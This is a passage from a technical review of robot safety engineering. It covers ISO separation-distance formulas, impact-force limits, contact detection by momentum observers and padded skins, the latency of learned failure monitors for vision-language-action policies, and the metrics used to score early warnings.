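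Szabo and colleagues built a complete system to test the formula. Two laser scanners, about 5 metres apart and 0.4 metres above the floor, scanned for moving legs. A computer estimated each person's position and speed, calculated the required distance and sent a stop command if the person was closer than that. In measurements on the robot and scanners, detection took 0.251 seconds on average and the robot's reaction took another 0.113. Adding a statistical margin to both raises the total to about 0.40 seconds, and the researchers used 0.41.

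The connection between the scanners and the robot was not designed to be fast, and the paper says that such delays would be unacceptable in real use. The test is therefore better evidence of whether the method works than of how quickly it can react.

For safety, the test used a mannequin on a rolling platform, which was pushed towards the robot while the robot moved back and forth over about 2 metres. Infrared cameras measured both positions independently, with an error of up to 5.3 cm. The robot passed if it stopped before the distance between its gripper and the middle of the mannequin fell below 1.15 metres, the sum of 0.9 metres around the person and 0.25 metres around the robot.

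The robot passed at 0.5 and 1.0 metres per second, but at 2.0 it was still moving at the threshold. Szabo and colleagues suggest that errors in the mannequin's measured position could explain this. The brakes may also have contributed. The formula requires the worst-case deceleration, but the researchers used the estimate of 5.0 m/s². Their margin allowed for values as low as 4.55, which would have added about 10 cm to the required distance at 2.0 metres per second with a person approaching at 1.6.

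The printed calculation also leaves out the 0.25 metres around the robot, adding only the 0.9 metres around the person. In one trial at 0.5 metres per second, the researchers assumed a walking speed of 2.0 metres per second and obtained a required distance of 2.15 metres. If the software used that value, a mannequin approaching at 2.0 metres per second while the robot moved towards it would have crossed the threshold after 0.40 seconds, just before the robot began to brake. The robot passed, so the mannequin was probably slower, and the trial is weak evidence that the system could handle the worst case.

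An error in the person's measured position adds the same amount to the required distance however fast the system reacts, but the effect of an error in their speed grows with the reaction time. If the system underestimates the speed by 0.5 metres per second, the distance calculated in the earlier example is 20 cm too short with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and 38 cm too short with 0.454 seconds. NIST's tracker used a constant-speed model of people's movement, so such an error is likely when someone standing still suddenly starts to walk.

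The scanners could also miss a person completely, in which case no safety distance would protect them. One person could block the lasers from reaching another, and the tracker ignored areas where a fixed object had stood during calibration. If someone moved the object afterwards, a person could walk through that area undetected. The researchers wrote software that marked the hidden areas, but they had not yet connected it to the part that stops the robot.

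### Where the formulas stop applying

ISO 13855 assumes that people walk towards a machine or reach into it. It does not cover running, jumping or falling, and it applies only to people aged 14 or over. Those limits may suit a factory, but a home robot has to cope with a toddler running into the kitchen or an elderly person stumbling against the counter. At 3 metres per second, a running child would travel 2.3 metres in the 0.754 seconds that the robot with the slower monitor needs to stop.

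The standard also excludes falling loads and thrown or spilled material. A designer can use the formulas to calculate when the arm will stop, but a glass slipping out of the gripper will still fall, and the stop itself can spill boiling water from a cup. If the gripper holds a knife, the designer can at least add the blade's length to the distance.

Learned monitors make the reaction time uncertain. ISO defines response time as a maximum, which engineers can often derive from the design of a conventional safety controller. A neural network on a general-purpose computer may have to wait for other programs or for its next turn to run. If one call in twenty is unusually slow, ten independent measurements will include no slow calls about 60% of the time.

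The reaction time can exceed even a correct maximum for the computation time if the network runs only once per policy step. In the kitchen example, a person could appear just after a call to the network and go undetected for 0.8 seconds before the next call. If that call takes 0.454 seconds to return a result, the reaction time is 1.254 seconds and the required distance is 3.9 metres, again before adding C.

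*Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* (2025) describes a system that locates people's bodies with deep learning and adjusts the robot's speed, so the robot can work faster when everyone is far away. The speed it chooses is safe only if the system always finds the person within the delay its designers assumed. The monitors that Agia and Römer and colleagues built do not locate people, so a short latency in their tests would not by itself supply the values these formulas need.

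## Detecting collisions and clamping by touch

Even a well-chosen separation distance can fail if a scanner misses a person or a child runs faster than expected. The robot then has to detect the collision by touch. Touch is clearer evidence than a camera image, but it comes only once the arm is already pressing on someone. Whether an alarm still helps depends on how fast the force rises.

### The first milliseconds of an impact

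ISO/TS 15066 models an impact as two masses with a spring between them. One is the robot's effective mass, which is the inertia a person feels at the point of contact. The other is the effective mass of the body part, and the spring is the soft tissue. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, derive the peak force from this model. The robot arrives at speed v and compresses the spring until both masses move at the same speed. The total momentum does not change, which determines that speed, and the spring stores the kinetic energy that the masses have lost:

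½μv² = F²/2k, so F = v√(μk).

Here k is the stiffness of the tissue and μ is the reduced mass, m_R·m_H/(m_R + m_H), where m_R is the robot's mass and m_H is the body part's. The force peaks after a quarter of an oscillation, or (π/2)√(μ/k).

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) lists the standard's values as 0.6 kg and 75 N/mm for a hand, and 40 kg and 25 N/mm for a chest. Its table applies them to a robot with an effective mass of 10 kg. A hand lying on a counter or a back against a wall cannot move away, so the calculation treats its mass as infinite.

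| Contact | Time to peak | Peak force at 0.5 m/s | Speed that gives 280 N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand, free to move | 4 ms | 103 N | 1.36 m/s |
| Hand against a counter | 18 ms | 433 N | 0.32 m/s |
| Chest, free to move | 28 ms | 224 N | 0.63 m/s |
| Chest against a wall | 31 ms | 250 N | 0.56 m/s |

A free hand is so light that the robot knocks it aside, but a hand against a counter takes more than four times the force. A wall behind the chest makes little difference to the force, because a 40 kg torso hardly moves during the impact.

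The standard allows the robot's effective mass to be estimated as half the mass of the moving parts plus the load. Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces*, put the moving parts of the KUKA LBR iiwa, a collaborative arm, at about 20 kg, which gives the 10 kg in the table. The real value changes with the arm's posture and the direction of the impact. In earlier tests, Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2020) drove two arms down onto a force gauge and found that the forces varied by more than 100% across the workspace and were highest low down and close to the robot's base. The forces in the table could therefore easily be wrong by a factor of two.

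### How much force the standard allows

The standard's limit is 140 N for the hand and chest and 65 N for the face. These limits apply to quasi-static contact, in which the robot presses slowly or keeps pressing, as when it clamps a hand. For transient contact, which lasts less than half a second, Zanella and colleagues report that the standard allows at least twice as much force, or 280 N for the hand and chest. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 contains the same limits.

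At 0.5 metres per second, the robot in the table stays within the transient limit for a free hand and for the chest. If the hand is on the counter, the robot exceeds the limit by more than 50%. If the hand is still trapped half a second later, the lower limit of 140 N applies.

The limits are based largely on a University of Mainz study in which researchers measured when slow, sustained pressure began to hurt at 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults. The limits therefore mark the onset of pain, which normally comes well before injury, but the study did not include children or frail people. More recent experiments used a pendulum as well as slow pressure on over 100 people, and DGUV reports that these experiments produced both transient and quasi-static limits for all 29 places. DGUV warns against combining new limits with the old stiffness values, because robot tests would then give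 incorrect results.

The standard also limits pressure, which matters for pointed objects. Pain in the arm begins at 100 to 300 newtons per square centimetre, according to *Adaptive Electronic Skin Sensitivity for Safe Human-Robot Interaction* (Rustler, Misar and Hoffmann, 2024). A fork held by the gripper, with a tip of one square millimetre, would reach that pressure at 1 to 3 newtons, a force so small that few robots can detect it.

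### Inferring contact from the joints

An arm can detect contact without any sensors on its surface. A common method is the momentum observer, which compares the arm's actual momentum with the momentum it should have if nothing were touching it. It works in four steps:

1. The controller calculates the momentum from the measured joint speeds and a model of the arm's mass.
2. It predicts how the momentum should change, given the motor torques, gravity, friction and the forces that the arm's own motion produces.
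3. It subtracts the predicted momentum from the actual momentum. The difference comes from something the model leaves out, such as a hand in the way.
4. It multiplies the difference by a gain K to estimate the external force, and includes this estimate in the next prediction so that the result settles at the true value.

For an arm that moves along a line, starting from rest, the calculation is

F̂ = K·(m·v − ∫(F_m − β + F̂) dt),

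where F̂ is the estimated external force, F_m is the motor force and β covers friction and gravity. An arm with an effective mass of 10 kg moving at 0.5 metres per second has a momentum of 5 kg·m/s. If a hand pushes back with 50 newtons for 10 milliseconds, the momentum drops by a tenth, and nothing in the model accounts for the loss.

The estimate lags behind the true force. When a constant force is suddenly applied, the estimate closes 63% of the gap in a time of 1/K, where K is the gain. This time was 50 milliseconds in the tests described in *Towards Human-Robot Collaboration with Parallel Robots by Kinetostatic Analysis, Impedance Control* (Mohammad, Schappler and Ortmaier, 2023). A higher gain shortens the lag but amplifies noise in the measured speed.

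The observer cannot distinguish the force of a hand from an error in its model. If a joint has 10 newtons more friction than the model assumes, the estimate shows a force of 10 newtons when nobody is touching the robot. Mohammad and colleagues compared their estimates with a force sensor and found errors of up to 10 newtons, so they set the alarm threshold at 12 newtons. Their robot had motors without gearboxes, which keeps friction low.

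In *Reacting to Contact*, Bhatia, Mason and Johnson (2022) swung a short link into a force sensor, using the same type of motor with and without a nine-to-one gearbox, and detected contact from the motor current. They detected contact at about 3 newtons without the gearbox but only at about 41 newtons with it, because some of the force was lost in the gears before it could affect the current.

Unfamiliar loads cause the same problem. If an arm running a learned policy picks up a bottle one kilogram heavier than the load in the arm's model, the observer registers about 10 newtons of extra force for as long as the arm holds it. The controller has to either weigh the bottle after lifting it or use a higher threshold and detect collisions later.

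### Measured detection delays

Published delays range from under 10 milliseconds to almost 300, but they come from very different robots and collisions.

| Robot and sensor | Contact | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel robot, motor current | Platform hits a soft traffic cone | about 10 ms |
| Same robot | Links hit the cone | 20–27 ms |
| Same robot | Two links clamp the cone | 33–58 ms |
| Mobile base at rest, torque sensors at the wheels | Dummy hits it at 0.5 m/s | 45–95 ms |
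| Same base, moving at 0.22 m/s | Base hits a dummy | 105 ms |
| Arm with electronic skin | Simulated ball touches it | up to 290 ms on average |

Mohammad and colleagues measured detection delays of 9 to 58 milliseconds in a parallel robot, which moves a shared platform with three chains of links. Its motors stay on the base, so the moving parts are light. The robot hit or clamped a cone at 0.4 to 0.9 metres per second. In the clamping test, the momentum observer took 58 milliseconds to detect contact, while a variant designed to converge faster took 33. Low friction and a light structure make detection faster, so an ordinary geared arm may well take longer to detect contact.

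*Full-Body Collision Detection and Reaction with Omnidirectional Mobile Platforms* (Kim, Llado and Sentis, 2015) describes a mobile base with torque sensors next to its three wheels. The sensors detect a push anywhere on the body, including on the wheels. When a sliding dummy hit the base at rest, detection took 45 milliseconds with a thin plastic bumper and 85 to 95 milliseconds with sprung bumpers. When the base was moving, detection took 105 milliseconds with a sprung bumper.

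Rustler and colleagues covered a Universal Robots UR10e arm with air-filled pads that detect contact from a rise in pressure. The longest average reaction time in their simulation was 0.29 seconds, and the real arm was slower. Much of this delay is specific to the experiment. The researchers read the pressures only 30 times per second through a maintenance connection, whereas the pads normally send a stop signal directly to the robot's safety inputs. They also made the pads less sensitive whenever they expected a weak impact.

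### Why weak contacts take longer to detect

In the skin simulation, slower reactions tended to occur in weaker impacts. The correlation between reaction time and estimated force was −0.86, and when reactions took more than 0.2 seconds, the estimated force averaged 60 newtons, far below the limit of 280. This is partly because Rustler and colleagues set each pad to one of three thresholds based on the force that the standard's formula predicted, and used the least sensitive one below 140 newtons. The forces are estimates from the formula, not measurements, but with the real arm, a gauge recorded lower forces than the formula predicted, so the 60-newton average is probably not too low.

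Physics would produce much of the same pattern even with a fixed threshold. If the robot keeps its speed v while pressing on something of stiffness k, the force reaches a threshold F_s after

t = F_s/(k·v),

as Bhatia and colleagues derive. With a threshold of 12 newtons and a soft pad of 3 N/mm, that takes 8 milliseconds at 0.5 metres per second and 80 milliseconds at a tenth of the speed.

The observer's lag has a similar effect. With a lag of 50 milliseconds and the same threshold, a sudden force of 80 newtons triggers the alarm after 8 milliseconds, one of 20 newtons triggers it after 46 milliseconds, and one of 11 newtons never does. A detector that also catches gentle touches can therefore have a longer average delay than one that misses them, but the delay at the highest forces matters most for safety.

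### Can a stop reduce the first peak?

Even the fastest of these detectors seems too slow for a hard impact. The force on a free hand peaks after 4 milliseconds, while the shortest measured detection delay is 9 milliseconds, after which the robot still has to brake. The force on the chest peaks later, after 28 milliseconds, but a robot that detected the contact after 10 milliseconds and immediately braked at the NIST robot's rate of 5.0 m/s² would have slowed by only 0.09 m/s by then. With the NIST robot's actual reaction time of 113 milliseconds, it would not have started to brake.

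If so, the designer has to limit the first peak in advance through the robot's speed, mass and padding. Halving the speed halves the force in every case. Halving the robot's effective mass from 10 to 5 kg lowers the force on a hand against the counter by 29%, but on a free hand by only 3%, because the reduced mass of the pair depends almost entirely on the much lighter hand.

Svarny and colleagues tested this in their 2022 experiments with 2250 collisions between three robots and a force gauge as stiff as a hand. The robots were a UR10e, a KUKA iiwa and a conventional industrial robot weighing about 255 kg. In some runs, air-filled pads on the robot triggered a stop on contact, while in others the same pads only cushioned the impact. Two of the seven researchers work for the company that makes the pads.

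When the gauge could slide away, the stop made almost no difference to the peak force. On the UR10e, padding alone lowered the peak by 40%, and padding with a stop lowered it by 39%. On the iiwa, the reductions were 46% and 45%. Even without pads or collision detection, the industrial robot stayed below 280 newtons at speeds up to 0.6 metres per second, because the gauge and its slider weighed only 5.3 kg and moved away. These results support the argument for free collisions.

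### When the body part cannot move away

With the gauge fixed in place, how the robot stopped made a large difference. On the UR10e, pads that triggered a safeguard stop reduced the first peak by 10% compared with no pads, and pads that triggered an emergency stop reduced it by 56%. The reaction times were similar, so the difference came from what the arm did after the signal. On the iiwa, with its own torque monitoring set to a category 1 stop, padding alone lowered the peak by 26%, and padding with a category 0 stop lowered it by 67%.

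Stopping the robot can reduce the first peak when the body part is trapped, at least if the robot has sensitive pads. The pads trigger at about 2 newtons and compress by up to 16 millimetres. Full compression takes at least 32 milliseconds at 0.5 metres per second and 80 milliseconds at 0.2, which probably gives the robot time to slow down before the hard surface underneath reaches the hand.

The robot's reaction matters even more after the first force peak. Without pads or torque monitoring, the iiwa exceeded the gauge's 500-newton range even at low speeds. The UR10e usually bounced back from the gauge, but after an emergency stop it kept pressing against it, though with less than 140 newtons. The iiwa exceeded 140 newtons in some tests even with pads. The stop that gives the lowest peak may therefore leave a hand trapped until the robot moves again to release it.

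The measurements also show that the standard's formula is rough. For a trapped hand, it allows the UR10e to move at 0.26 metres per second under the 280-newton limit and 0.13 under the 140-newton limit. With pads and an emergency stop, the arm met both limits at 0.45 metres per second. But in one direction, without pads and with the least restrictive safety settings, it exceeded 280 newtons at 0.2. From the force and duration of the impacts, Svarny and colleagues calculated that the arm sometimes behaved as if its effective mass were 60 kg instead of the expected 12.5 kg, and they suggest that the controller's behaviour contributed. A designer who relies on the formula alone could therefore set the speed too high or too low, so the researchers recommend measuring the forces on the actual robot in its workplace.

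### Soft covers and slow contact

Padding reduces the peak force and delays it. If a pad with a stiffness of 3 N/mm covers the robot in the first table, the peak force on a free hand at 0.5 metres per second falls from 103 to about 20 newtons and comes after 22 milliseconds instead of 4. A 10-millisecond detector could then raise an alarm before the peak, although the padding would already have made the impact mild.

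A cover can absorb only a limited amount of energy. Svarny and colleagues extend the standard's formula by adding the energy that the cover stores, ½k_s·d², where k_s is its stiffness and d is the distance it can compress. A cover with a stiffness of 3 N/mm that can compress by 16 mm stores 0.38 J. A robot with an effective mass of 10 kg moving at 0.5 m/s has 1.25 J of kinetic energy, so if it hits a hand on the counter, the cover compresses fully and the peak force is still about 360 N. Designers also can't pad the tip of a fork or the blade of a knife.

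When the dummy hit the resting mobile base at 0.5 metres per second, the force on the magnetic bumper, which has springs and a latch that yields on impact, peaked about 140 milliseconds after contact. The alarm came at 85 milliseconds, so the claim that no detector acts before the first peak does not hold for this longer cushion. But Kim and colleagues put the time to detect a collision and reverse at roughly 100 milliseconds, so the reaction can influence only the last part of the impact. The sprung bumpers also delayed the alarm by 40 to 50 milliseconds compared with thin plastic, but they were still the better choice because they reduced the peak torque at the wheels by about 20%.

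Low speed gives a detector time to respond, even without padding. If an arm closes on a hand against the counter at 0.05 metres per second and its motors hold that speed, the force rises by 3.75 newtons per millisecond and would pass 140 newtons after 37 milliseconds. An observer with a 50-millisecond lag and a 12-newton threshold raises the alarm after 19 milliseconds, when the force is 71 newtons. Even if the controller needs another 2 milliseconds to react, braking at 5.0 m/s² stops the arm before the force reaches 100 newtons. At 0.5 metres per second, the same observer raises the alarm after 6 milliseconds, but the force is already above 200 newtons and the arm has hardly begun to slow. A speed limit therefore protects a trapped hand both by lowering the first force peak and by leaving time for the arm to stop.

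Moving more slowly can increase the impulse of a contact, which is the force added up over the contact's duration. Bhatia and colleagues measured this with a gearless robot hand at speeds of up to 0.15 metres per second. The impulse fell as the speed rose, because a slower finger pushes for longer before the force reaches the threshold. A conventional geared gripper showed the opposite trend, because the impact of its heavier moving parts dominated. The standard limits force and pressure, so for a person's hand the slower approach is still safer. For a light object such as an upright bottle, a long, gentle push may do more harm than a short tap.

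## How long a learned monitor takes to produce an alarm

A robot's joint sensors can deliver new readings hundreds of times per second. A learned monitor usually needs a camera image, and many also need the policy's own output, which arrives only a few times per second. If someone puts a pan down in front of the moving glass, five delays can pass before the robot reacts:

1. The robot carries on with its current chunk until the policy takes its next observation.
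2. The camera records an image and sends it to the computer that runs the policy.
3. The policy processes the image and outputs a new chunk.
4. The monitor computes its score and compares it with the threshold.
5. The robot's program reaches a point at which it accepts the alarm.

The first four make up the detection latency. The fifth belongs to the response time, because it comes after the alarm, but it depends on the same software and is easiest to work out with the others.

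### A worked example

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes VLA-TuG, a small network, or probe, that reads a VLA's internal signals at every policy call and estimates whether the run is about to fail. In one set of simulated tasks, the robot executes 8 commands per call at 20 commands per second, so each policy step lasts 400 milliseconds. On a fast desktop graphics card, the policy call takes 54 milliseconds and the probe adds 0.12 milliseconds.

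If the pan lands just after an observation, the next observation comes 400 milliseconds later and the score 54 milliseconds after that. In those 454 milliseconds, an arm moving at 0.5 metres per second travels 23 cm. If the pan lands at a random moment, the next observation comes half a policy step later on average, so the average delay before the score is 254 milliseconds, in which the arm travels 13 cm.

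The same probe also ran on a real arm, which executed 6 commands per call at 50 per second.

| Part of the delay | Simulation | Real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next observation | up to 400 ms | up to 120 ms |
| Camera and transport | not included | not included |
| Policy call and probe | 54 ms | about 60 ms |
| Longest total | 454 ms | about 180 ms |

In the kitchen example, the pan landed 10 cm ahead of the glass, and the monitor of an arm that braked evenly had 140 milliseconds to produce an alarm. With the simulated schedule, the next observation would have to come within 86 milliseconds of the pan landing, which happens about one time in five. With the real arm's schedule, it happens two times in three. Both estimates assume that the probe recognises the danger in the first image that shows the pan.

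For a probe like this, the sampling period adds far more delay than the computation. The wait for the next observation makes up 88% of the 454 milliseconds. Eliminating the probe's computation time would save 0.12 milliseconds, while executing four commands per call instead of eight would save 200 milliseconds. Podolinsky and colleagues also conclude that faster probes bring little benefit, because the policy's rate limits how soon any probe can react.

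There is also a limit to how much shorter policy steps can reduce the delay. If the policy ran without a break, a change just after an observation would take 108 milliseconds to affect the output, with 54 until the next observation and 54 for the policy to produce a result. The processor would then have no time for anything else. *vla.cpp* (2026), which presents software for running VLAs on different computers, describes a related trade-off in which executing more commands per call reduces the computation per command but delays feedback. Its tests include a policy with chunks of 50 commands. At 20 commands per second, a robot that executed all 50 would go 2.5 seconds without using a new image.

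The totals in the table leave out the camera. A camera that takes 30 images per second can delay a fresh image by up to 33 milliseconds, plus the time for exposure and transfer. In one test in *vla.cpp*, the network between a robot arm and a separate computer added about 161 milliseconds, three times as long as the policy call in the example above.

### When computation takes longer than the wait

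When the policy runs on a slower computer, the sampling period no longer accounts for most of the delay. *vla.cpp* reports about 470 milliseconds per chunk for a similar VLA on an AGX Orin, a compact computer built for robots. The robot executed seven commands from each chunk. At 50 commands per second, seven commands last 140 milliseconds, so computing a chunk would take more than three times as long as the motion it produces.

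Even on faster computers, many policies need longer than 54 milliseconds. *Robotic Manipulation is Vision-to-Geometry Mapping* (2026) lists eight policies that take about 100 to 330 milliseconds per call. Most of these figures come from the policies' original papers, so the hardware differs as well as the networks. OpenVLA takes about 160 milliseconds per call and outputs only one command each time. If it runs continuously, it takes a new observation only when the previous call finishes, so a change can go unnoticed for up to two calls, or about 320 milliseconds.

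The monitor's own computation can also be slow. *Foresight* (2026) describes a monitor built on a world model, a large network that predicts how the scene will change if the robot carries out its planned commands. Each call takes 182.8 milliseconds on an H200, a data-centre graphics processor, and the small network that turns the prediction into a failure score takes only 0.08 milliseconds of that. Adding this monitor to the simulated schedule above would raise the longest delay from 454 to 637 milliseconds.

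### What different monitors cost

Podolinsky and colleagues timed VLA-TuG and several other monitors on the same computer, so these figures are easier to compare than figures from separate papers.

| Monitor | Graphics card | Main processor |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE, small network with memory | 0.07 ms | 0.86 ms |
| VLA-TuG | 0.12 ms | 0.94 ms |
| ActProbe | 0.15 ms | 0.11 ms |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.41 ms | 5.4 ms |
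| Euclidean distance search | 13 ms | 369 ms |
| STAC | 21 ms | not given |

SAFE, an earlier probe, also reads the policy's internal signals. ActProbe reads only the commands, and Agia's monitor STAC compares consecutive chunks. The two distance methods compare the policy's internal signals with those recorded in earlier successful and failed runs.

Most of these figures cover only the time to turn the policy's output into a score. They exclude the policy call, which a robot needs with or without a monitor. STAC's figure also includes the time to sample ten plans from the policy at every call, while the other monitors use only one plan.

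The Euclidean search is slow because it compares each new step with every stored one. It keeps 3,056 megabytes of data, enough for about 124,000 steps if each number takes four bytes, and the search takes longer with every run that engineers add. The Mahalanobis method avoids the search by summarising the successful and failed runs as two statistical distributions.

On the main processor, the Euclidean search takes almost a whole policy step. The robot starts a new chunk as soon as the policy call ends, so the score would arrive 369 milliseconds into a 400-millisecond motion. An alarm could then prevent only the last 31 milliseconds of the motion that triggered it.

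*ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that its probe takes about 3 milliseconds per call, twenty times the figure in the table. That time covers the whole process of running the probe online, which may explain much of the difference. Both figures are less than 1% of a 400-millisecond policy step, so the difference hardly affects when an alarm comes.

### Sentinel's fast and slow monitors

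Some failures are hard to recognise from the policy's signals alone, because a robot that smoothly puts the glass in the wrong place produces consistent plans throughout. In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024), Agia and his colleagues therefore combined two monitors in a system called Sentinel. STAC checks for erratic motion at every policy call, and a vision-language model checks whether the robot is making progress. A vision-language model answers written questions about images.

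The slow monitor sends the model video of the run so far, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit. The model reasons about the robot's progress and then classifies the run as fine or failed. The time limit helps the model distinguish a slow robot from one that will not finish. The model needs video because single images proved too ambiguous. In the box-closing task, GPT-4o classified every successful run as a failure when it was given only one image.

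In simulated tests where the robots mostly failed by making no progress, STAC alone detected 44% of failures. The two monitors together detected 93%, with a 7% increase in the false-positive rate. The researchers also tested Sentinel on a real robot that pushed a chair under a table, with ten successful and ten failed runs. STAC detected eight of the failures, after 9.8 seconds on average, and GPT-4o detected nine, after 12.9 seconds. Together they detected all ten, after 9.6 seconds.

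These times are measured from the start of each attempt, so they include the period before anything went wrong. They also appear to exclude GPT-4o's response time, because Agia reports that it averaged 14 seconds, longer than the 12.9 seconds the model supposedly took to raise the alarm. If GPT-4o also took 14 seconds to respond in the chair test, its alarms would have reached the robot about 27 seconds after the start.

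STAC can also take much longer to raise an alarm than its 21 milliseconds of computation, because it adds up the differences between plans over the whole run. Suppose its threshold is 40 and each normal policy step adds 1. If the plans become erratic after 10 steps and each further step adds 5, the total passes the threshold after another 7 steps, or 2.8 seconds at 400 milliseconds per step. If they become erratic after 30 steps, it takes only 3 more. Using a running total helps STAC detect small but persistent inconsistencies, but makes it slower to react to a sudden one early in the run.

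Agia's team queried this 2024 model over the internet, so 14 seconds is not a reliable estimate for newer models or models that run on the robot. Large supervisors still need much more computation than small probes. *ReAP* (2026) notes that many camera-based monitors use models with billions of parameters, and that some must also reason in words before they answer.

### A quick check before a full diagnosis

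To avoid running a large model continuously, *ROBOBRIDGE* (Yoon, Yoo and colleagues, 2026), which adds planning, monitoring and recovery to an existing policy, calls the large model only after a smaller monitoring model has stopped the robot. The smaller model checks about five times per second whether the current action is going as expected, and outputs only a yes or no and a confidence value. It runs separately from the control loop, so the policy does not wait for it.

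If the monitor reports a failure with enough confidence, the robot halts immediately. A large model, Claude Opus 4.6 in most of the tests, then diagnoses the cause and chooses whether to repeat the action, compute a new path, make a new plan, or re-examine the whole scene first. Yoon and colleagues do not report how long this diagnosis takes, but the arm is stationary during it.

For a collision, the delay that matters is therefore the quick check's. At five checks per second, a new check starts every 200 milliseconds. If each takes 200 milliseconds to finish, a change that occurs just after an image is taken can go unnoticed for 400 milliseconds. That is much shorter than 14 seconds but longer than the 140 milliseconds available in the pan example. The method also depends on it being safe to stop the arm, which it is not if the arm is pouring.

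In simulated kitchen tasks that excluded picking up and placing objects, adding this monitoring raised the success rate from 6.6% to 14.7% with Claude Opus 4.6. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, the rate stayed at 6.3%. Using a faster but weaker model for the diagnosis could therefore remove the benefit of stopping in time. The robot could not recover from some failures because it had already changed the scene too much for another attempt to succeed.

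### Using the large model only in training

*RAFAIL* (Schneider, Welte and Rayyes, 2026) avoids the delay by using large models only before deployment. Vision-language models identify the objects that matter in recordings of successful demonstrations. They then compare short clips to determine which is further along in the task and in which a given pair of objects matters more. For example, the gripper and cup matter most while the robot reaches for the cup, and the cup and bowl matter most while it pours.

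Small networks learn to reproduce these judgements, and the policy then learns to output them along with its commands. When the robot runs, the monitor tracks the objects, encodes the shape and position of each pair, and measures how unusual the pair looks for that stage of the task. It raises an alarm only if an unusual pair is also important.

Schneider and colleagues tested RAFAIL on 178 runs of a real arm, in which it placed an object in a bowl, set a fallen cup upright or poured a ball from a cup. RAFAIL detected 58.5% of the failures and raised false alarms in 11.6% of the successful runs. Without the rule about important pairs, it detected 85.9% of the failures but raised false alarms in 69.8% of the successful runs. The large model's judgement is therefore still useful when the model is no longer running.

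However, a monitor like this can only apply what it learned beforehand. GPT-4o in Sentinel could comment on an unexpected object, whereas RAFAIL may miss a failure involving something outside its list, or a force that does not show in the geometry. RAFAIL's speed is also uncertain. Schneider and colleagues describe it as lightweight but give no running time, and tracking several objects in every image takes some computation.

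### Computing while the robot moves

The 454 milliseconds in the worked example are based on asynchronous inference, in which the policy starts its next call before the robot has finished the current chunk. The arm keeps moving while the policy computes. In synchronous inference, the arm finishes the chunk, waits for the policy and then moves again.

With synchronous inference, the 54-millisecond call lengthens the interval between observations to 454 milliseconds and the longest delay to 508. The arm stands still during each call, so it travels at most 20 cm during the longest delay, compared with 23 cm in the asynchronous case. A person walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second keeps moving during the call, and covers 81 cm in the synchronous case and 73 cm in the asynchronous one. Which method is better therefore depends on whether the arm or the other object is moving.

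*VLALagBench* (2026) compares such execution modes across policies, tasks and speeds, and uses the results to predict which mode suits a given computer. It measures task success, so the best mode in its tests may not produce the earliest alarms.

Asynchronous inference also affects the fifth delay, the wait until the robot accepts an alarm. VLA-TuG's score is ready almost as soon as the new chunk, so the robot can discard the chunk before executing any of it. With a monitor as slow as the one in *Foresight*, the designer must either have the robot wait for the score before executing each chunk, which adds a 183-millisecond pause at every policy step, or let it start moving at once and receive any alarm almost halfway through the chunk.

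An alarm at that point should be able to interrupt the motion. If the program accepts alarms only between chunks, as in the handover that Chen tested, the robot keeps moving for another 217 milliseconds. At 0.5 metres per second, it travels an extra 11 cm solely because of the software's design.

### Shared processors and unusually slow calls

A robot often runs its policy and its monitor on the same graphics processor, so a monitor that works directly from camera images may have to wait for the policy to finish. If the monitor needs 10 milliseconds and a 54-millisecond policy call has just started, its result may take 64 milliseconds. This wait does not matter much for a probe that needs the policy's output anyway. STAC can slow down the policy itself, because it samples ten plans.

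Running the monitor on a separate processor removes the queue but may add a delay for sending the data. It also keeps the monitor working if the policy's computer freezes. But the probe in the worked example would still fail, because it has nothing to read when the policy stops producing output.

Published timings usually come from a computer with little else to do. Podolinsky and colleagues report the median of up to 2,000 steps after a warm-up, so half of the steps took longer than the reported time. *Foresight* gives the mean of 100 calls, also after a warm-up. Its calls varied by only about 0.1 milliseconds, but nothing suggests that the processor was doing other work during the test. These figures are useful for comparing monitors, but a safety calculation needs the worst-case execution time, which is the longest the computation can ever take.

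Even thousands of measurements cannot establish the longest time a monitor call can take. Suppose an engineer times 2,000 independent calls and none takes longer than 60 milliseconds. The engineer can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1 call in 670 is slower than that. A robot that calls the monitor every 400 milliseconds could still have a slow call every four and a half minutes on average.

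Engineers can instead enforce a limit with a watchdog, a simple timer that stops the robot if no score arrives by a deadline. In the worked example, a deadline of 100 milliseconds after each scheduled observation would cap the delay at 500 milliseconds, even if the network froze. The timer has to run on separate, reliable hardware. Because every late score stops the robot, whether or not anything is wrong, a deadline close to the usual computing time would stop it often. A later deadline would let the robot travel further before stopping.

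## How early warnings are measured

In the examples so far, timing starts at a known moment, such as when a pan lands on the counter. In most tests of learned monitors, nobody knows exactly when a run started to go wrong. Researchers let the policy attempt a task many times, note when the monitor first raises an alarm in each run, and summarise how early the alarms come. The same recordings can give very different results depending on the measure.

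### Four measures

The simplest measure is the normalised detection time. If the first alarm comes at time t_alarm in a run of length T, it equals

t_alarm / T.

An alarm 5 seconds into a 20-second run gives 0.25. Researchers average this over failed runs only.

A monitor can achieve a perfect average of 0 by raising an alarm at the start of every run. Römer and colleagues therefore proposed a measure that combines timing with accuracy. Ordinary balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs without an alarm. In time-weighted accuracy (TWA), each detected failure counts as one minus its normalised detection time:

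TWA = ½ · [Σ(1 − t_alarm/T) / N_fail + N_quiet / N_success].

The sum covers the detected failures, and N_quiet is the number of successful runs without an alarm. A monitor scores 0.5 if it raises an alarm at the start of every run, if it never raises an alarm, or if it waits until the end of each run and then judges it correctly. The average of 0.65 that Römer and colleagues report for their monitor, FIPER, is therefore only 0.15 above the score of a useless monitor.

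Podolinsky and colleagues compare each alarm with an annotated failure time, t_fail. Their early true-positive rate is

(failed runs with t_alarm ≤ t_fail) / N_fail.

An alarm counts as early even if it comes in the same policy step as the failure, which leaves almost no time to react. Alarms after the failure time count as misses, no matter how much of the run remains.

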